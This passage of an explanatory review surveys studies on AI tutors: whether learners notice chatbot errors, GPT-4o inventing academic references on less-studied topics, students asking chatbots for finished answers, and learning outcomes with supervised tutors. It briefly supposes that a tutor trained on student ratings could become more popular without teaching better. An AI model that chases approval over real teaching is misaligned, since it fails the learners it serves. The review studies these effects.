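The LearnLM team cautions that mathematics questions have exact answers and well-understood wrong ones, so the trial provides little evidence about history or literature. A tutor can also teach badly without saying anything false about the subject. *EduWild* (2026) analyzes 900 real conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up. The failures it identifies include missing a mistake in a learner's calculation and repeating an explanation after the learner has said it didn't help. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), on children learning to program in Scratch, has a separate category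 for replies that diagnose a mistake the child hasn't made.

### Whether learners notice

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners catch errors by building a chatbot for introductory statistics and programming it to make specific factual errors about the topic they were studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

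According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in scores shows that many did not notice. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although it is hard to attribute such a large gap to those differences alone.

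Learners who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Many decided whether to check a reply based on whether it conflicted with what they already knew, which does not work for someone who knows little or is mistaken. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors, while those who trusted the chatbot less reported more. Li suggests that teachers might wait until students have learned the basics before introducing chatbots, and then use them for revision.

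In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 mathematics learners to feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always right improved more than those with none, but so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Learners given only wrong feedback were more confused and took longer, and the researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback, although this did not significantly change how much anyone learned.

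This offers little reassurance to users of real tutors, which are right most of the time, because someone who gets only wrong feedback has many chances to become suspicious. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time, which is closer to ordinary use, showed no significant improvement.

The kind of error probably matters as well. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that people learned more from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. A learner can pick up a sound method from a solution that adds two numbers wrongly, but the errors in Li and colleagues' study concerned the idea the learner was trying to understand.

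Children can catch a language model's mistakes on material they already know. Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils do mathematics with a robot running on ChatGPT, and most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base made errors of its own, more often on some problems than on others, so Bastani and colleagues could compare its error rate on each problem with students' scores. Their estimates imply that access to GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100 on problems it always got right and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where it always used a wrong method. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as wrong methods did, although high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to spot. The researchers concluded that students were simply copying the answers.

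Changing how a chatbot writes can help somewhat. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up to Li and colleagues' experiment, shorter replies made learners better at detecting faulty logic. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people trust longer explanations more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led fewer learners to adopt its wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Learners who stop using the chatbot also need another source of help.

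### Invented references

A student writing an essay may also ask a chatbot for sources. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) tested whether invented references are more common on less-studied topics. In June 2025 the researchers had GPT-4o write one general and one specialized literature review on each of three mental disorders, asking for at least 20 citations per review. They chose major depression because it is widely known and heavily researched, body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance) because it has had less attention, and binge eating disorder as an intermediate case.

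The researchers then looked for all 176 references in academic databases and on publishers' sites. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched an existing publication, even if other details were wrong.

| Topic | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Real and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 68 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 28% | 43% |
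| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |

Overall, 20% of the references were invented and another 36% had errors. The abstract gives the total as "nearly two-thirds", but the two figures add up to 56%. The most common error was a wrong DOI (digital object identifier), the code that links to a paper online. Of the invented references with a DOI, 64% linked to a real paper on something else, so a student who clicks the link may think the reference is genuine.

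Narrower questions did not always produce a higher share of invented references. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references in the specialized review, which covered digital treatments, and 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented 24% in the specialized review and 32% in the general one. Each figure comes from a single review, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

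The difference between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing, and it is consistent with models recalling facts better when their training text mentions them often. It may also help explain why models invent references at all, since Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for them to do so. Papers on less-studied disorders may appear in fewer places than most papers, or the model may have stored them less reliably. Linardon could not check either explanation, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data.

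GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and OpenAI has since removed it from ChatGPT. Its 20% rate is close to the 18% that an earlier study found for GPT-4 and well below the 55% it found for GPT-3.5, though that study covered different topics. A current chatbot can search for each paper before citing it, which should prevent most invented citations. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support, as audits of AI search have found.

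### What students ask for

Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the solution, and GPT Base usually gave one, since its instructions were to help with the problem and follow the student's requests carefully. GPT Tutor's instructions were to never give the full solution, to ask what the student had tried, and to start with the smallest useful hint. Students sent more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked it for help or offered their own attempts.

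Students' demand for finished answers seems strong when nobody is supervising them. FutureEd describes research which found that, by late 2025, the average time spent on math word problems had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, but hardly at all among fifth graders. The researchers think some students spend only seconds on a problem because AI answers it for them. On college placement tests, the time fell when students were unsupervised and returned to normal under supervision.

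In Sierra Leone, by contrast, students tried to understand the material in over 90% of their conversations with Gemini, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. They used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature, in lessons their teachers led. This shows that students will ask for explanations in a setting like that, but it does not show what they would ask for when alone with homework due the next day.

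Telling students how to use a chatbot has had less consistent effects than giving the chatbot tutoring instructions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews two experiments. In one, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. Those with ChatGPT did no better on a later test than those without it, even with written advice on using it to learn. In the other, 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. A structured prompting guide raised their scores considerably, while AI without the guide made almost no difference.

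Refusing to give answers can also frustrate students. LearnLM often continued asking questions after a student had understood, and teachers stepped in because students were losing patience. One teacher described the typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A company that judged its tutor by how much students enjoyed each reply might remove the questions that make them think.

Students are poor judges of what helps them learn. Those who used GPT Base did worse on the later exam but did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better than students without AI. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment, people rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than the answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably help them learn more. Adding a personalized explanation to a standard one made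 no detectable difference either. Preference training on such ratings could make a tutor more popular without making it teach better.

### Accurate tutors and learning

Giving a student a correct answer can do harm if it replaces the effort of working the answer out. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Base raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without either tutor, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students.

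GPT Base's errors might seem the obvious cause, since students had practiced with an unreliable tutor. However, each exam problem resembled a particular practice problem, and the researchers found no clear sign that students did worse on an exam problem when GPT Base had used wrong methods on its counterpart. Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of the loss, in points out of 100, came from errors:

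loss ≈ 3.5 + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9) ≈ 5.5 points

The second term is the effect of wrong methods and the third is the effect of arithmetic errors, each multiplied by how often they occurred. By this estimate, students would have lost 3.5 points even if GPT Base had always been right, so nearly two-thirds of the harm did not come from false answers. The 3.5 figure is imprecise and the true value could be zero, so the experiment does not prove that a perfectly accurate version would have harmed learning. But it gives little reason to think that accuracy alone would have fixed the problem.

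Students did learn more with a different tutor when teachers led the lessons. In Sierra Leone, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Guided Learning with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Teachers used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and their students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in classes that continued their ordinary lessons. That is enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Teachers designed and led the activities, so the gain may not come from Gemini's replies alone. It also does not show how accurate those replies were.

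In the British trial, the LearnLM team found that students solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time after a supervised chat with LearnLM, 61% after a chat with a human tutor and 56% after a pre-written hint. The gap between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance, but both did better than the hints. Eedi had designed the hints carefully, and they were presumably accurate, so they probably did worse because students couldn't respond to them.
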